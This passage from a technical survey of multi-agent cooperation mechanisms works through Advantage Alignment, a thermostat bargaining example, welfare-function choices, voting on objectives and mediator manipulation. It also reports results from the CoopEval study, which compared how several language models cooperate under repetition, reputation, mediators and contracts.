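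Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, kept total wealth high in groups of up to ten agents. It belongs to opponent shaping, a family of methods in which an agent takes into account that the others are learning too. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces agent $i$'s advantage $A_t^i$ with

$$A_t^i + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \ne i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^i\Big)A_t^j,$$

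where $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. If things have gone better than expected for the agent so far, actions that help others get extra credit. If they have gone worse, such actions lose credit. Early in training, the critic lags behind the improving policies, so most results look better than expected and the rule favours cooperation. This bias fades as the critic catches up.

The comparison is not entirely even, because all companies shared one set of network parameters under Advantage Alignment, as did all investors, while the main selfish baseline used separate networks. Duque and colleagues say that sharing parameters helped their method and hurt the baseline, so they compared each at its best. But sharing parameters can produce cooperation by itself, which is why Ivanov and colleagues avoid it. Summed rewards also do not fail in every environment. Gemp and colleagues used five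 agents with a common goal as their upper benchmark in Clean Up, and the seven agents that Willis and colleagues trained did well when they shared rewards almost equally.

### An agent that gains from disagreement

In the thermostat example, both agents gain if neither pushes, but that changes if one has a much better heater. Suppose effort reduces agent 1's payoff by $0.1\,a_1^2$ and agent 2's by $10\,a_2^2$, instead of 0.5 times the square for both. The best responses are then $a_1 = 10(1-x)$ and $a_2 = -0.1(1+x)$, which puts the room at 0.89 degrees, close to agent 1's target.

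| Outcome | Temperature | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.89 | −0.129 | −3.937 | −4.07 |
| Neither pushes | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Best outcome agent 1 accepts if agent 2 stays idle | 0.724 | −0.129 | −2.97 | −3.10 |

The total is still highest when neither agent pushes, but agent 1 would lose 0.871 by agreeing to that. If refusing the mediator restores the equilibrium, agent 1 will refuse, because it accepts only outcomes that give it at least its equilibrium payoff of −0.129. If agent 2 stays idle, the best such outcome for the group is for agent 1 to heat the room to about 0.724 degrees, which achieves a little less than half of the possible gain. Agent 2 can also compensate agent 1 by doing some of the heating, but this raises the total only to about −3.07.

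A payment from agent 2 to agent 1 solves the problem. Agent 2 gains 2.937 if neither pushes, so any payment between 0.871 and 2.937 leaves both better off. If agent 1's only penalty for pushing is losing the payment, the payment must be at least 0.909, because agent 1 can get −0.091 by heating while agent 2 is idle.

Threats are a poor substitute. To make refusal worse than −1 for agent 1, the mediator would have to make agent 2 cool the room with an effort of at least 2.32. That would leave agent 2 with about −57 whenever agent 1 refused, and learning agents do sometimes refuse. A planner could ban pushing without asking either agent. The ban would raise the total by 2.07 but leave agent 1 worse off.

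Payments also have a drawback, because they reward the ability to do harm. The original agents each get −1 under the mediator. If agent 1 buys the better heater before they negotiate and agent 2 keeps its old one, they would get −1.63 and −7.83 without an agreement. If they agree not to push and split the resulting gain equally, agent 2 pays agent 1 about 3.1 per round. Agent 1 would therefore profit from buying the new heater at any price below about 3.1 per round, even though the heater never runs.

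### Sum, minimum or Nash welfare

All payments from 0.871 to 2.937 give the same total payoff, so choosing among them requires another measure, such as the minimum or Nash welfare. The minimum is the payoff of the worst-off agent. Nash welfare is the product of the agents' gains over a benchmark, here the equilibrium. For the agents with effort costs of 0.1 and 10, the two measures lead to different payments.

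| Objective | Payment to agent 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Anything from 0.871 to 2.937 | −0.129 to 1.937 | −3.937 to −1.871 |
| Minimum | 0.871 | −0.129 | −1.871 |
| Nash welfare | 1.904 | 0.904 | −2.904 |

Maximising the minimum favours agent 2, the worse off of the two, which gives up only what is needed to get agent 1's consent. Maximising Nash welfare gives both agents the same gain of 1.033, which seems fair only to someone who accepts the equilibrium as the starting point.

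In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice should depend on which comparisons between agents the designer can defend. They begin with three axioms: society should prefer one outcome to another if every agent does, the ranking of two outcomes should depend only on the agents' payoffs in those two, and tiny changes in payoffs should not reverse a clear ranking. A single score calculated from the agents' payoffs can represent any ranking that satisfies these axioms. The designer's knowledge then narrows down the formula for that score.

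| What the designer can compare | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Minimum |
| Gains and losses, but not who is better off overall | Sum, possibly weighted |
| Nothing between agents, only each agent's own gains | Nash welfare |
| Both gains and overall levels | Average with a correction for inequality |

The minimum also requires a preference for equality. Nash welfare needs an exception to the second axiom, because the benchmark affects the ranking of other outcomes.

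The thermostat example shows why it matters whether the agents' payoffs are comparable. If agent 1 reported its payoffs in units a tenth as large, its numbers would be ten times as big, and the temperature with the highest sum would move from 0 to about 0.76 degrees, although neither agent's wishes had changed. Without payments, maximizing Nash welfare gives about 0.80 degrees in either unit. It is therefore a safe choice when nobody can check the units, but here it lowers the total from −2 to −3.44.

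Hall and colleagues simulated a server that divides its transmission power among three video streams with connections of varying quality. Maximizing the sum of frame rates gave power to the streams that gained the most frames per unit of power and left the others with little or none. Maximizing Nash welfare divided the power equally as long as no stream had reached its full frame rate. Maximizing the lowest frame rate pushed the streams toward equal frame rates, however much power the weakest connection used.

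They also warn against minimizing inequality on its own. By the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, costs of 3 and 3 are better than costs of 1 and 2, even though both agents prefer 1 and 2.

In a game played over time, the designer must also decide when to apply the score. In one of Hall and colleagues' examples, two agents face the same task twice. An agent that does the task alone loses 10 units of utility, while if they share it, each loses 8. If the designer scores each round separately, sharing is better, because the worst-off agent loses 8 instead of 10. If the designer scores the total over both rounds, taking turns is better, because each agent loses 10 instead of 16. If a coin flip decides who does the task each time, each agent's expected loss is also 10, but half the time the same agent does it twice, so the worst-off agent loses 15 on average.

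### Voting on the objective

A planner could let the agents choose the measure. In the framework for Social Environment Design that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, agents state their preferences before each round, and a voting rule turns these into the planner's objective. In their example, agents pick apples that can run out, and the planner taxes the harvest in three brackets and returns the money in equal parts. Its objective is

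$$\eta \cdot (\text{total apples}) + (1-\eta) \cdot (\text{apples of the worst-off agent}).$$

The example uses a simple voting rule that sets $\eta$ to the agents' average selfishness on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner for a selfish population therefore gives weight to the total. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published code but no experimental results.

*Social Environment Design (SED)*, a set of slides on the project, instead has agents vote for a number $p$ in a family of welfare functions. The usual formula for such a family is

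$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The $p$-mean of the agents' payoffs is their average at $p = 1$. It approaches Nash welfare with a benchmark of zero as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum payoff as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. For payoffs of 1 and 9, these scores are 5, 3 and 1. Payoffs of 4 and 4 score 4 on all three measures, so they rank below 1 and 9 on the average but above them on Nash welfare and the minimum.

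Agents can misstate their preferences in such a vote, a problem Zhang, Zhao and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose seven agents vote on $\eta$, the planner takes the average, and six of the votes average 0.4. If the seventh agent wants 0.6, it gets 0.43 by voting honestly and 0.49 by voting for 1. Using the median would remove this incentive to misstate preferences if each agent only wants the result to be as close as possible to its own ideal.

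Letting the thermostat agents vote on the objective does not settle their conflict, because their disagreement about the temperature carries over to the vote. Agent 1 would vote for Nash welfare, which gives it 0.904, and agent 2 would vote for the minimum, which limits its loss to 1.871.

### When the mediator is biased, misinformed or manipulated

So far, the mediator has pursued its intended goal. If it doesn't, consent still offers some protection. In the original thermostat example, suppose the mediator secretly works for agent 1. Agent 2 gets −3 by refusing, so the mediator can push agent 2's payoff down to −3 but no lower. It can have agent 2 heat the room by 0.59 and agent 1 by 0.09. Agent 1 then gets about −0.11, while agent 2 does most of the heating that makes the room too warm for it. Agent 2 still has no reason to refuse, and an observer who checked only how often the agents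 delegate would see nothing wrong.

Under a planner, agent 2 would not have even that minimum. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues include the planner's own preferences in the vote so that their framework also covers planners with moral commitments and auctioneers who only want revenue. The operator of such a system therefore needs to disclose how much weight the planner's preferences get.

A mediator meant to raise welfare can still have wrong information. Agents can leave a voluntary mediator that serves them badly, as in the restaurant experiment, but only after they notice. Hall and colleagues recommend that designers rely on measurable quantities, because agents cannot misreport a meter reading. A measurement is good enough if it ranks outcomes as the agents' true payoffs would. The accuracy required depends on the welfare function. For the sum, the designer must know how to convert each agent's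 readings into a common unit, but an unknown scale for each agent does not change how Nash welfare ranks outcomes.

Agents that report their own circumstances may lie. In the negotiation over the better heater, agent 1 could claim to own one without buying it. A mediator that believed the claim would propose the same payment of 3.1. If agent 2 also believed the claim, it would accept and end up with −4.1, instead of the −3 it would have got without an agreement.

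Manipulation can also work through options that nobody intends to choose. Hall and colleagues describe a rule that makes agents comparable by dividing each agent's cost by the range of costs it could face. Outcome X costs two agents 2 and 4, outcome Y costs them 4 and 2, and outcome Z costs them 3 each, so X and Y tie. If the costs of Z change to 1 and 8, the rule ranks X above Y, although the costs of X and Y are the same as before. An agent that can influence the estimates for Z can therefore decide between X and Y. The second axiom excludes such rules.

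A mediator can also cause harm even when it works exactly as its members want. Tewolde and colleagues point out that cooperation among some agents may be collusion against others. Firms that delegate their pricing to a common mediator could raise their joint profit at the expense of customers, and the firms' welfare would not include the customers' losses.

### Four mechanisms compared on language models

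Most experiments test one mechanism with agents built for it, which makes the mechanisms hard to compare. Language models can read the rules of any game, so Tewolde and colleagues could test several mechanisms on the same six models in *CoopEval*. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximize its own points.

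They played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 1.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other 2 less. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
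- In the public good game, three players decide whether to contribute.

Besides mediators, the study tested repetition, reputation and contracts. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. Like the contracts described earlier, the contracts in this study needed everyone's acceptance.

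The table gives average payoffs on the scale used earlier, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The last column describes a simulated population in which the more successful models become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, full records | 0.23 | |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | |
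| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all models except GPT-4o almost always defected. Reputation helped least of the mechanisms. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They cooperated least with partners who had just defected, defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. Fuller records made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly.

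The players proposed and voted on both mediators and contracts. A mediator proposal had to state what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegators. Each player could endorse as many proposals as it liked, and a random draw broke ties.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public good game because some models' proposals often failed: GPT-4o's in both games, Qwen3-30B's in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the public good game. One good proposal was often enough, since the other players could vote for it. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B then often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains why contracts did better than mediators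 at first. The difference disappeared once selection had made those two models rare.

Contracts also produced unequal results. The Gemini version without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Claude averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Payments let a model take more than its share of the gain, and better negotiators seem to have done so. The inequality is less visible in the figures after selection, because the models that did badly have largely left the population.

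Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do the same if players are likely enough to meet others again. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. The proof therefore doesn't distinguish among the four mechanisms, although they performed very differently.

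Full cooperation benefits every player in all four *CoopEval* games, so the study tests whether the models can reach an agreement that suits them all. It does not test what they do when a strong player would lose by cooperating, as agent 1 does because of its better heater. The players also cannot change the environment in any of the games.

### What each mechanism requires

The mechanisms have different requirements, and a designer may be able to meet only some of them. In the table, the agents have different owners unless otherwise noted.

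| Mechanism | Consent | Money | Information | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the total reward | Every owner must agree, unless one owns all the agents | None | All agents' rewards during training | Control over every agent's training |
| Learned reward sharing | Every owner must adopt the method | None, since only learning goals change | Honest reports of rewards | Agents must really learn from the shared reward |
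| Repetition with punishment | None | None | Other agents' past actions | The agents punish each other |
| Mediator that acts for delegators | Each agent can refuse | None | Who has delegated, and which actions raise welfare | The mediator controls delegators' actions and keeps to its plan |
| Mediator that recommends or informs | Each agent can ignore the advice | None, unless it offers rewards | The agents' payoffs, or facts they cannot observe | The mediator keeps to its announced rule |
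| Contract between agents | Everyone it binds must accept | Transfers between agents | The actions or states that trigger a payment | Transfers happen automatically |
| Payments from outside | None for rewards; charges need consent or authority | A budget, unless charges cover the cost or the promises never fall due | The agents' payoffs, or time to learn them | The payer keeps its promises |
| Planner | None | The cost of monitoring or rebuilding | How agents will behave once they have adapted | Power to tax, forbid or rebuild, and to stop agents from undoing the change |
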